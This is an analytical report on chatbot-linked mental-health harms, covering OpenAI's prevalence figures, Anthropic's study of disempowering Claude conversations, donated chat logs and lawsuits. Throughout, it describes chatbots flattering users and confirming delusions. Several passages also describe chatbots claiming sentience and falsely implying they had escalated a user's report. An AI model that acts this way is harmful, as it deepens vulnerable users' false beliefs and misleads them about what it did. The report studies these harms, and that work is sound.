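| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

OpenAI gave only the percentages. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted them into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare", which is a fair description of the percentages but not of the number of people.

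The share of users covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* added up the three groups and got nearly three million people. The groups overlap, so this sum counts some people more than once. The true total is between 1.2 million, with complete overlap, and 2.96 million, with none. OpenAI has not published the size of the overlap.

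A weekly figure also isn't enough to estimate how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, but about 29 million if they were different people each week.

The message shares suggest that most of the 560,000 flagged users sent only a few flagged messages that week. At July's rate of 18 billion messages a week, 0.01% is 1.8 million, or about three per flagged user. The October total was probably higher, but the average would still be small.

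### What the categories cover

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the signs of each problem and how the model should respond. It started with psychosis and mania because they are fairly common emergencies with intense symptoms. It did not give depression its own category, reasoning that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form.

The mental health guide also covers milder signs such as "isolated delusions", but the published 0.07% refers to emergencies related to psychosis or mania. It is unclear how many of the people in that figure had delusions but no other symptoms. This matters because Hamilton Morrin's first cases were of that kind. Brooks's therapist did not consider him psychotic, so even an accurate classifier might not have counted him.

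To estimate emotional reliance, OpenAI looked for signs that a user's attachment to the model was harming them. Chats seldom contain direct evidence of such harm unless the user mentions something like a cancelled dinner or a neglected job.

None of these signs is a diagnosis. A psychiatrist examines the patient, asks about sleep and drugs, and may talk to the family, but a classifier has only text. It could flag a novelist's draft as a confession, or miss a manic user who writes only about physics.

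The signs are also not evidence that the chatbot caused harm. According to the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American charity cited by Platformer, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. ChatGPT would therefore receive many messages about suicide even if it never made anyone worse. The survey covers a year and one age group, so its figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 0.15%. But the gap is so wide that many people with suicidal thoughts presumably never state them explicitly to ChatGPT.

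OpenAI's count also doesn't reflect what ChatGPT answered. A user who mentioned a suicide plan and then called a crisis line at ChatGPT's suggestion counts the same as one who received instructions. OpenAI has published the number of users at risk, but to estimate harm it would also need the share who got a bad answer and what happened to them afterwards, neither of which it has published.

### Why rare events are hard to count

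OpenAI warned that small differences in method can change its figures considerably, and explained why in a footnote about precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true, and recall is the share of true cases that are flagged. Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms, which can easily outnumber the true cases when those are very rare.

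OpenAI published no accuracy figures with its estimates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company checks one million users, of whom 700, or 0.07%, really show signs of psychosis or mania. Its classifier catches 90% of them, or 630, and misses 70. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,300 users, or 999 people. Only 39% of the 1,629 flags are therefore correct. If the company published the raw count, it would report a prevalence of 0.16%, more than twice the true rate.

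A false-positive rate of 1%, which would be acceptable for many purposes, would produce about 9,993 false alarms. Only 6% of the flags would be correct, and the raw count would be 15 times the true number.

A company that knows its error rates can correct the raw count:

p = (f − a) / (r − a)

Here p is the true prevalence, f is the share of users flagged, r is the recall and a is the false-positive rate. In the first case, (0.00163 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) gives 0.0007, or 0.07%, which is the true prevalence. But the correction depends on an accurate estimate of a. If the company believed its false-positive rate was 0.05%, it would estimate a prevalence of 0.13%, nearly nine times the 0.014% it would get if it believed the rate was 0.15%.

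The false alarm rate is easy to misjudge. If the true rate were 0.1%, staff who carefully checked 10,000 unaffected users would expect about ten false alarms. By chance, they might well find five or fifteen, and so estimate the rate at 0.05% or 0.15%. A more precise estimate would require checking far more people, which is difficult because the conversations are private.

OpenAI did not say whether its 0.07% figure is raw or corrected. If it is raw, the false-positive rate must have been below about 0.07%, because false positives cannot outnumber flags. The estimate is best read as an order of magnitude. It probably means hundreds of thousands of people a week, but there is no good reason to prefer 560,000 to 300,000.

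### Better scores on hard tests

OpenAI presented the estimates in an announcement about safer answers. It had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. It estimated that, in real conversations, the updated model's answers fell short of the company's guides 65% less often than those of the 15 August version of GPT-5 for mental health and for suicide, and about 80% less often for emotional reliance. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of answers to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

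OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the safety document released with the model, reports how often the August and October models avoided forbidden content in tests. On prompts with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, the rate rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. On emotional reliance, it rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. Scores on the two existing self-harm tests rose less, from 87.4% to 93.3% for users who express intent and from 80.5% to 89.0% for requests for instructions.

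OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was bound to score poorly. Its 27.3% score therefore does not mean that ChatGPT failed nearly three-quarters of its distressed users that month. According to the addendum, the tests for mental health and emotional reliance did not exist when OpenAI released the August model. That release came almost four months after the sycophancy rollback.

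Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 answers from the new model and its predecessors. They found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the category. They agreed on whether an answer was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, which OpenAI described as fair. If they had approved half of the answers, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. That is similar to the agreement on delusions among the raters of the Human Line reports. OpenAI did not publish how often experts agreed that a user showed signs of psychosis, though the prevalence estimates depend on that judgment.

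### Anthropic's study of delusions and dependence

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers, from Anthropic and two outside institutions, used Clio, an automated analysis tool, so no one read the conversations.

OpenAI had counted users who showed signs of trouble. Sharma and colleagues instead rated each conversation with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that it would lead the user to hold false beliefs, adopt Claude's moral judgments in place of their own, or act against their own values. The possible ratings were none, mild, moderate and severe.

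The risk of false beliefs, termed "reality distortion potential", comes closest to a delusional spiral. It is severe if the chatbot confirms delusional beliefs or presents fabricated information as fact, and the user hardly objects. In one example from the rating guide, a user claims to predict the price of Bitcoin from the phases of the moon and wants to invest their life savings, and the chatbot calls the method a possible "genuine edge". Ordinary calculation mistakes and role-play that the user understands as role-play do not count.

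A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as those about coding, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these for all three risks and for four circumstances that might increase them: treating the AI as an authority, attachment, dependence and vulnerability. Where the risk was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief or done something they regretted.

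About 1,140 conversations in the sample (0.076%) were rated as having severe potential for reality distortion. About 720 (0.048%) showed signs of actual distortion, in which the user had come to believe something false. These 720 could have been rated either moderate or severe. About 7,200 conversations had one of those ratings, so roughly one in ten of them showed signs of actual distortion.

Clio's summaries describe one cluster of conversations in which users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another cluster, Claude endorsed users' claims to be time travellers or "Galactic Commanders". Some users asked whether they were crazy and took the reply as evidence that they were not. The risk usually grew during the conversation.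 Among users who seemed to have adopted a false belief, some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

These patterns closely resemble those reporters and relatives had described in ChatGPT users months earlier, so they were not unique to ChatGPT. Anthropic drew the same conclusion and expects similar patterns in any widely used assistant. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% of them would be 76,000.

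### How far to trust the ratings

The researchers tested the rating model on 50 conversations that a person had also rated on all seven scales. The model's rating matched the person's 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Many of its errors would therefore move a conversation between moderate and severe, which affects the severe count much more than the overall results.

The base-rate problem applies here too, though the screening reduces it. The rating model rated about 1,140 of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, or about 1%. If it wrongly rated 1% of them as severe, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, nearly the entire count. A test on 50 conversations cannot rule out such an error rate, since by the rule of three even a perfect result would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. The detailed summaries make it implausible that most of the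 cases are false, but they don't establish what share is.

The small screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger one would have rated as a moderate or severe risk. The published range for actual reality distortion, 0.045% to 0.052%, accounts for chance in drawing the sample but not for such errors. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not high-precision estimates.

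The researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples for testing whether the classifier could detect signs of actual harm. They think the 0.048% figure is probably too low, since people may act on a false belief and never tell Claude.

### Approval and a rise after May 2025

Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time but keeps chats longer if users rated them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers therefore analysed more than 500,000 rated chats from late 2024 to late 2025.

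Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds. The same weakness in approval data had misled OpenAI in April. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. A company that relied on bad ratings to find harm would therefore learn about regretted actions sooner than about delusions.

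Sharma and colleagues also checked whether Anthropic's training would reward such answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a decision or confirm a claim, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model (also called a reward model) to select among them. The selected answers were not much better or worse than answers picked at random, so this model did not encourage disempowering answers and would not have removed them through training.

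The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The new models alone probably do not explain the rise, because it continued over several months and a new model would more likely have caused a sudden jump.

The share of risky conversations could rise without any change in behaviour if people change what they rate. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 500 are complaints about simple errors. If a better model cuts those complaints to 100, the 20 risky conversations are now out of 600, and their share rises from 2% to 3.3%. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. The researchers ruled out a shift towards personal topics as the explanation, because the risk also rose within those topics, but they could not separate the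 remaining causes.

### What a single transcript leaves out

Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately to protect privacy. A user might ask Claude in January whether to answer a friend's message, in February whether the friend is good for them, and in March for a text that ends the friendship. Each request might deserve a mild rating, which between one in 70 and one in 50 conversations received for each type of risk. Only someone who saw all three would notice that the user was gradually handing decisions about the friendship to Claude.

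Regret is just as easy to miss. A user who sends the message in March may regret it in June but say so only in a new conversation, to another chatbot, or not at all. The researchers compare this with people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later. They found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a moral judgment against their own values, but they warn that their method could hardly have detected one.

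OpenAI counted users by week, which is better suited to people who have many short chats. But a weekly share does not distinguish someone who mentions despair once from someone who mentions it every week for half a year, and the second case is much closer to what dependence usually means.

Following people for longer is technically possible, as OpenAI and MIT's study of heavy voice users showed. But a company would have to build a psychological record of each user, which many would find more intrusive than an occasional count. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss what develops across them. It suggests studying users across their exchanges as a next step.

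### Criticism and the companies' answers

Steven Adler, who had studied Brooks's transcript, responded in an essay in The New York Times the day after OpenAI's announcement, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. He called the figures a small step and objected that they lacked historical comparisons. Two weeks earlier, Altman had said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues. The 0.07% prevalence covers a single week and cannot support that claim, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the rate in the spring was, say, 0.03% or 0.2%. Adler asked for regular reports, perhaps every quarter, and noted that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish them on other kinds of harm.

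OpenAI had anticipated part of this objection, saying that its tools would keep changing and that later measurements might not be directly comparable with earlier ones. A company can get around this problem by running the new classifier on old conversations, as Anthropic did with its rated chats.

Another worry is that companies choose what to release. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, quotes Adler's earlier warning that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". She notes that OpenAI put the reduction of 65% to 80% in the subtitle of its announcement. Futurism's *By the Numbers* cites a similar point from Wired that OpenAI measured its improvement with its own benchmarks. The criticism applies less to the prevalence figures, which brought OpenAI bad headlines.

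OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke told Platformer that the company was still exploring easier ways to connect people with human help, such as a button to call a hotline, and that it hoped to use ChatGPT's memory to understand why a person was struggling. Platformer's columnist wanted new figures within six months or a year, to show whether the harms had become less common.

Anthropic published the full instructions for its classifiers so that others could apply them to other chatbots, and *Who's in Charge?* appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Outsiders can judge the method and try it on chats that users donate, but they cannot repeat the count on Anthropic's conversations. They have neither the data nor the classifiers behind OpenAI's estimates. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, published in June 2026, Mills Rodrigo still blamed the "intentional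 opacity" of the big companies for much of what doctors and lawmakers did not know.

### Figures from 2026

By February 2026 OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users. If the shares from October had stayed the same, about 630,000 users would have shown signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.35 million would have shown signs of suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI's later figures mostly describe its models' answers. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, OpenAI said GPT-5 had cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, its newer models followed its policies in roughly 99% of answers, against 86% for an earlier model. That is a large improvement, but if each answer has an independent 1% chance of failing,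 a conversation with 50 answers has about a 40% chance of at least one failure.

Outside researchers also found progress. A team from City University of New York and King's College London reported that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions. Anyone with an account can run this kind of test, so outsiders can check whether the models have improved, but they still depend on OpenAI for estimates of how many people are in trouble.

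In October 2026 OpenAI also published its first report on teenagers. They spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. The average is a poor guide to heavy users like Adam Raine, and if there were a hypothetical ten million teenage users, 2% would be 200,000. OpenAI added that users stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared. Without a comparison group that saw no reminder, it is impossible to tell how many would have stopped anyway.

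On the day the report came out, Common Sense Media published results from its tests of ChatGPT's version for teenagers, which is supposed to alert parents to dangerous conversations. Its staff had set up more than a dozen accounts and used them to discuss suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Alerts often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that the links between parent and teen accounts can take hours to activate, and that much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

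## Could the logs have shown the harms earlier?

When Allan Brooks stopped believing in his formula on 24 May 2025, OpenAI already had a full record of how the delusion had grown in his ChatGPT conversations. The company also had Adam Raine's conversations when he died in April. Steven Adler, who studied Brooks's transcript, argues that OpenAI also had the tools to notice what was going wrong. If he is right, the company could have recognised delusional spirals months before it published its first estimates in October.

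### Adler's test on Brooks's transcript

Adler applied classifiers that OpenAI developed for its study with MIT and made public earlier in 2025. The classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming his "uniqueness", according to Futurism. Adler lists these repeated flags among the important facts of the case that were not yet known, in extracts from his essay reprinted in *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025).

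Adler told Nolan that the classifiers could detect that ChatGPT was "over-validating" Brooks, but that "the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI did not say in its reply to Nolan whether anyone at the company had been running the classifiers on live conversations.

These two classifiers assess what ChatGPT wrote, so they reveal little about Brooks's state of mind. Agreement can also be appropriate, as when a student solves an equation correctly. Adler's test shows that ChatGPT flattered Brooks almost constantly. But Adler chose a transcript he knew had ended badly, so the test doesn't show that the same flags would have picked Brooks out from hundreds of millions of users.

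OpenAI could still have used the logs to detect changes in its model. Suppose the company had checked 1,000 random messages from each new version of GPT-4o, and the share showing unwavering agreement had risen from 30% to 40%. (These figures are invented.) The standard error, a measure of how much such a difference varies by chance, would be about two percentage points, so a ten-point rise would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting a change in the model takes far fewer conversations than finding a rare harm, and it requires comparison only with the previous version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the April update, and this one would have taken little effort.

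### The flags on Adam Raine's messages

Adler ran his test after the fact, but Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems assessed their son's messages while he was writing them. According to their complaint, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, the systems recorded 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 had a confidence score above 50%, and 23 scored above 90%.

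A company that acted only on scores above 90% would have ignored 94% of these flags. That rule may be sensible for single messages, which can be quotations, song lyrics or jokes, but it makes less sense for an account that is flagged repeatedly. Even 23 high scores from one teenager would have justified a closer look.

The parents' *First Amended Complaint* says that Adam's decline "followed a predictable pattern that OpenAI's own systems tracked but never stopped". *Litigation Case Study*, by the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, adds that the self-harm flags on his account increased tenfold. Some of that increase must reflect his heavier use. Orlins reported a tenfold rise in the share of Adam's chats that concerned self-harm. If his use and that share had both risen about tenfold, the number of flags would have risen about a hundredfold, so the two figures probably count different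 things or cover different periods.

OpenAI disputes the cause of Adam's death in court, Bloomberg Law reports. By the company's account, its chatbot referred him for help more than 100 times, so it evidently detected the subject of his messages. Both sides describe software that reacted to what Adam wrote, but they disagree about what should have happened next. According to Bloomberg Law, the plaintiffs argue in their complaint that OpenAI could have flagged his messages for human review.

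### Nineteen donated chat histories

Moore and colleagues looked for patterns in the chat logs of 19 people. From September 2025 to January 2026, they asked people who had been psychologically harmed by a chatbot to donate their logs, and they received more through the Human Line Project. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, an average of about 20,600 messages per person.

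The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes for things that users or chatbots did. They then used a Google language model to rate, from 0 to 10, how well each message fitted each code, given the three messages before it. A score of 7 was enough for a match on most codes, but the researchers required a 9 for those about suicide and violence, to reduce false alarms.

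Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and told users that their ideas had grand significance in 37.5%. The paper reports sycophancy of any kind in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another.

If only 15.5% of messages show delusional thinking, even among people known to have had delusions, a reviewer checking single messages would mostly see ordinary ones. But if the delusional messages were scattered at random, 20 messages from one of these people would include at least one about 97% of the time. They probably come in clusters, which would lower that chance, but a reviewer would still learn much more from several messages by one user than from the same number by different users.

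Suicidal thoughts were much rarer in the logs. The model flagged 81 messages, and two researchers who read them all confirmed 69. That is about 0.02% of all messages, less than the 0.05% that OpenAI later reported for ChatGPT as a whole. The proportion of suicidal messages would therefore have been a poor way to find these users, one of whom died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The lower figure does not mean that they were safer than average, because the definitions differ and the researchers had recruited for psychological harm in general.

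To test the model's ratings, the researchers had three people label each of 560 messages. The raters agreed with one another moderately well (kappa 0.613), and the model agreed with their majority label almost as well (kappa 0.566), matching it 77.9% of the time.

Agreement between the model and humans was poor in some categories, which the average doesn't show. For messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its own abilities, the kappa was only 0.08, barely better than chance. ChatGPT's promise to escalate Brooks's conversation belongs in this category, so a company using this tool could easily have missed the replies that led him to think he had already reported the problem.

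### The missing comparison

All 19 histories came from people who reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so every history contained them. The researchers also chose which behaviours to code partly by how common they were in these logs. They say that the codes can apply to harmless conversations and that nobody should use them to separate delusional logs from others.

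For example, one of the sycophancy codes covers replies in which the chatbot summarises what the user has said to signal understanding, and it applied to 36.3% of chatbot messages. Good tutors do this too. If ChatGPT did it just as often in conversations about tax returns, the code would be useless for finding people in trouble.

A test's usefulness depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how often it flags people in a delusional spiral divided by how often it flags everyone else. Suppose that one heavy user in 1,000 is in a spiral and that a test flags 90% of such users. If it also flags 60% of the others, the ratio is 1.5, and only about 0.15% of the flagged users are in a spiral, compared with 0.1% of all heavy users. If it flags 1% of the others, the ratio is 90 and the share rises to about 8%. Adler's figures and those of Moore and colleagues concern only how often a test flags people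 who are in a spiral.

A follow-up study, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), gives an idea of how much selection can inflate a rate. The researchers took short passages from 18 of the histories, chosen because the chatbot had behaved badly in them, and asked various models to write the next reply. Delusional behaviour appeared in 86.2% of the original replies. When GPT-4o, which had written most of them, received the same passages again, the figure was 50.3%. The researchers had expected such a gap because they had picked harmful conversations. Not all the original replies came from GPT-4o, which may explain some of the difference.

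Publicly shared chats come from far more people than any group of volunteers, but they are a skewed sample. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal analysed about 96,000 of them and The Washington Post about 47,000. People share conversations that they find funny, useful or important, so a shared collection, like the mail that reporters received, will tend to contain too many chats about grand discoveries and too few about suicide plans. It also doesn't record what happened to the user afterwards.

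OpenAI had better data than any of these outsiders. It could have compared a random sample of heavy users with the accounts of people who had written to Altman in March. It had made a similar comparison in its study with MIT, though not for delusions, before most of the known spirals began.

### What a search would have needed

A good search of the logs would have needed a definition of what to look for. Moore and colleagues revised their codes several times, partly because the model kept confusing role-play with sincere belief. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character, so no single label would fit the whole history. OpenAI published its clinical guides to psychosis and mania only in October 2025, after consulting mental health experts.

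The search would also have had to track accounts over time. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* mentions a claimed accuracy of up to 99.8% for detecting harmful content. If that meant wrongly flagging one harmless message in 500, ChatGPT's 18 billion messages a week would produce about 36 million false flags. An account that sent 300 harmless messages a day would get about 18 false flags in a month. Several hundred flags on one account would be very unlikely to arise by chance, though a novelist writing about suicide could get as many.

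Software that reads a whole conversation can judge such cases better, but it has much more to read. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes a program that checks every new message, along with the full preceding dialogue, for signs of one-sided emotional attachment. It uses an ordinary language model with a written prompt, so the basic technique was available by August 2025. Because the program rereads the earlier messages each time, it reads n(n + 1)/2 messages in total for a conversation of n messages. For Brooks's conversation, which had more than 10,000 messages, the total is over 50 million. A program that looks at only the three previous messages, like the one Moore and colleagues used, would read about 40,000.

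Privacy would have been a harder problem than cost. OpenAI already investigated accounts for abuse, but that gave it no obvious basis for reading the conversations of users who had broken no rule. Removing names is not enough to protect privacy in long transcripts. *DelusionEval* published only passages of up to about 20 messages, because its eight researchers, who checked the passages by hand, could not reliably remove identifying details from longer ones.

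Finally, somebody would have had to read the flagged transcripts. OpenAI later estimated that 560,000 people show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 93,000 hours a week, or more than 2,300 full-time staff. Discovering that the problem existed would have taken much less work. With the test whose flags are right about 8% of the time, 100 flagged transcripts would contain about eight delusional spirals. A test can be too inaccurate to justify contacting users or their families and still be accurate enough to show that a problem exists.

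The argument that OpenAI could have known earlier therefore holds even without a comparison group. The company only had to notice that unconnected users were having the same odd conversation, not identify every user at risk. A few dozen transcripts from the heaviest users would probably have been enough. Reporters and families later supplied some of the knowledge needed to interpret those transcripts, so the pattern looks more obvious now than it would have in March 2025. But the emails to Altman had already given OpenAI a reason to look.

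Brooks's attempt to report his own case suggests that the lack of someone responsible for reading the logs mattered more than the lack of a good classifier. He offered OpenAI's support staff his full transcripts, so they could have read them without violating his privacy or needing software to find them. Adler reports in *Chatbot Psychosis* that one of the generic replies encouraged him to give a thumbs-down to incorrect or problematic answers.

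### Safety summaries

In May 2026 OpenAI described a system that deals with part of the tracking problem. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about signs of danger in a user's conversations. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations. The company says it keeps them only for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when the model should write a summary and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

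A short summary is far quicker to read than thousands of old messages and reveals less about the user, but it can be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken summary could make ChatGPT respond cautiously to someone who had only been discussing a film.

OpenAI tested the system on difficult simulated conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The company did not publish the underlying rates. If the 39% is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 40% to about 56% of responses, or from 70% to about 97%.

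A system like this might have helped Adam Raine, whose warning signs built up over months. It probably would not have helped Brooks, because it covers only self-harm and harm to others, and he was talking about mathematics. In its announcement, OpenAI describes the summaries only as a guide for ChatGPT's answers and does not mention counting the users who have them or passing their cases to staff. The summaries could therefore make a conversation safer without anyone at the company learning about a new kind of harm.

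## What share of the discovery came from log analysis

OpenAI could probably have recognised delusional spirals from its logs in the spring of 2025. Working out how much of the discovery actually came from logs requires listing each discovery and deciding which channel to credit for it.

### Who reports AI incidents

The closest published attempt to measure this is *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024. Two researchers read each incident's entry in AIAAIC, a public repository of AI controversies, and noted who had first revealed it to the public. Victims and members of the public revealed the most incidents, and AI developers revealed few. The Digital Transformation Playbook, a podcast that summarised the study, gives their shares as 38% and 6%, which would mean developers revealed about 12 of the 202 incidents.

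Emotional harms may come to light differently from the 202 incidents in the study. Many of those incidents involved deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself knows at once that something is wrong, but a user in a delusional spiral usually doesn't. The study also doesn't separate problems that a company found in its logs from problems that it learned about from a customer and then announced.

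*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the reports that companies file with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. These filings are for investors, so a company could be the first to find a harm and have no duty to mention it there. General warnings are more common. For example, Alphabet had already disclosed the relevant type of risk when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, but that does not mean it had found a case.

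The big incident databases are of little help because they consist mostly of news reports. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, held 657 incidents in May 2024. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that four named contributors had submitted about half of them, and that The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times were the most common sources. The database records who wrote and who submitted each report, but the main fields listed in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) don't include who discovered the harm. Anyone who used the database to compare how harms were discovered would therefore conclude that the press had discovered nearly all of them.

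The AI Incident Database can also add entries long after the harm. Zane Shamblin died on 25 July 2025, and the database added an entry on his death on 8 November, two days after his family sued. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a similar monitor that collects news articles automatically. Its entry on the Greenwich killing, *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* (2025), includes a Fox News summary of The Wall Street Journal's investigation. Several articles in an entry can therefore come from a single discovery.

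In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) collected 71 news articles about 36 cases of emotional harm and classified the main evidence in 61 of the articles. The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 articles, family testimony in eight, a lawsuit in seven, and a police or medical record in one. The logs generally came from users or their families, so their large share isn't evidence that companies were analyzing logs.

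Chung and colleagues studied 71 news articles and recorded whether there was legal action for 45 of them. Lawsuits came up in 42 of those 45. But all 71 articles appeared between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026, after the first major press investigations and the Raines' suit, so they show what the press relied on once the harms were known and are poor evidence of who discovered them.

OpenAI credited automated monitoring with one discovery in 2025, a rise in content flags that led it to withdraw a version of o4-mini in June. The discovery concerned a fault in the model rather than users in distress. In August the company was still "developing tools to better detect signs of mental or emotional distress", according to a post that Transformer quotes. Those tools were meant to improve ChatGPT's answers, so the statement doesn't rule out unpublished searches of the logs.

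### Thirteen people

No published study answers this question, so the two counts below are original to this report, and no outside researcher has checked them. The first is a count of the people discussed so far whose names became public in 2025 because of an alleged emotional harm from their own use of a chatbot. Each case is credited to the channel that first made it widely known.

Twelve of the people already discussed meet these conditions. The thirteenth is Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in 2025. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1190*, her family reportedly found conversations in which she had confided suicidal thoughts to a ChatGPT-based chatbot she called "Harry". Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, described the conversations in a New York Times essay that August.

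Aggregate log analysis revealed none of the 13 cases. The press revealed seven: Eugene Torres, Alexander Taylor, Jacob Irwin, Allan Brooks, Thongbue Wongbandue, Stein-Erik Soelberg and Rottenberg. Lawsuits revealed five: Amaurie Lacey, Shamblin, Joshua Enneking, Joseph Ceccanti and Hannah Madden. Adam Raine's case became public through the court and the press on the same day.

The share for log analysis would still be zero if credit went to whoever first connected the chatbot with the harm. Relatives made that connection for Irwin, Wongbandue, Raine and Rottenberg, and probably for the four people whose families sued in November, which makes eight of the 13. Brooks recognised the harm himself.

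Companies design log analysis to protect individuals' identities, so a count of zero named victims was almost certain and doesn't show how useful the method is.

Only Raine's case, in which OpenAI's software allegedly flagged his messages, comes close to an exception. The count here excludes those flags because they concerned single messages rather than the chats of many users, and nobody at the company is known to have read them. Counting them as the first detection would raise the share to one in 13, or 8%.

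The count of zero covers only these 13 people. A company may have found someone else through its logs and handled the case privately, or described it without naming the person.

### Four harms and four stages

The second count covers kinds of harm, which suits log analysis better. For each harm, the table lists the channel that led at each stage of discovery, whether inside a company or in public, and the date. The word in brackets shows how certain the attribution to that channel is. Certainty is high if dated documents support the attribution, medium if it rests on later recollection or there are rival candidates, and low if the evidence is shared or disputed.

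| Harm | First signal | Confirmation | Attribution | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Users' complaints, by April 2025 (medium) | OpenAI, answering users' posts, 25–27 April 2025 (medium) | OpenAI's review of its training, 2 May 2025 (medium) | No known estimate |
| Delusional spirals | A widow in Belgium, 2023; for ChatGPT, users' emails and a mother's complaint, March 2025 (medium) | Press, 13 June 2025 (medium) | Press, June to August 2025 (medium) | Log analysis, 27 October 2025 (high) |
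| Suicide and self-harm | A widow in Belgium, 2023 (medium) | Press, 2023 (medium) | Lawsuits, from October 2024 (low) | Log analysis, 27 October 2025 (high) |
| Emotional reliance | Replika users, about 2020 (medium) | Log analysis and a survey, early 2025 (low) | A trial with log classifiers, early 2025 (low) | Log analysis, 27 October 2025 (high) |

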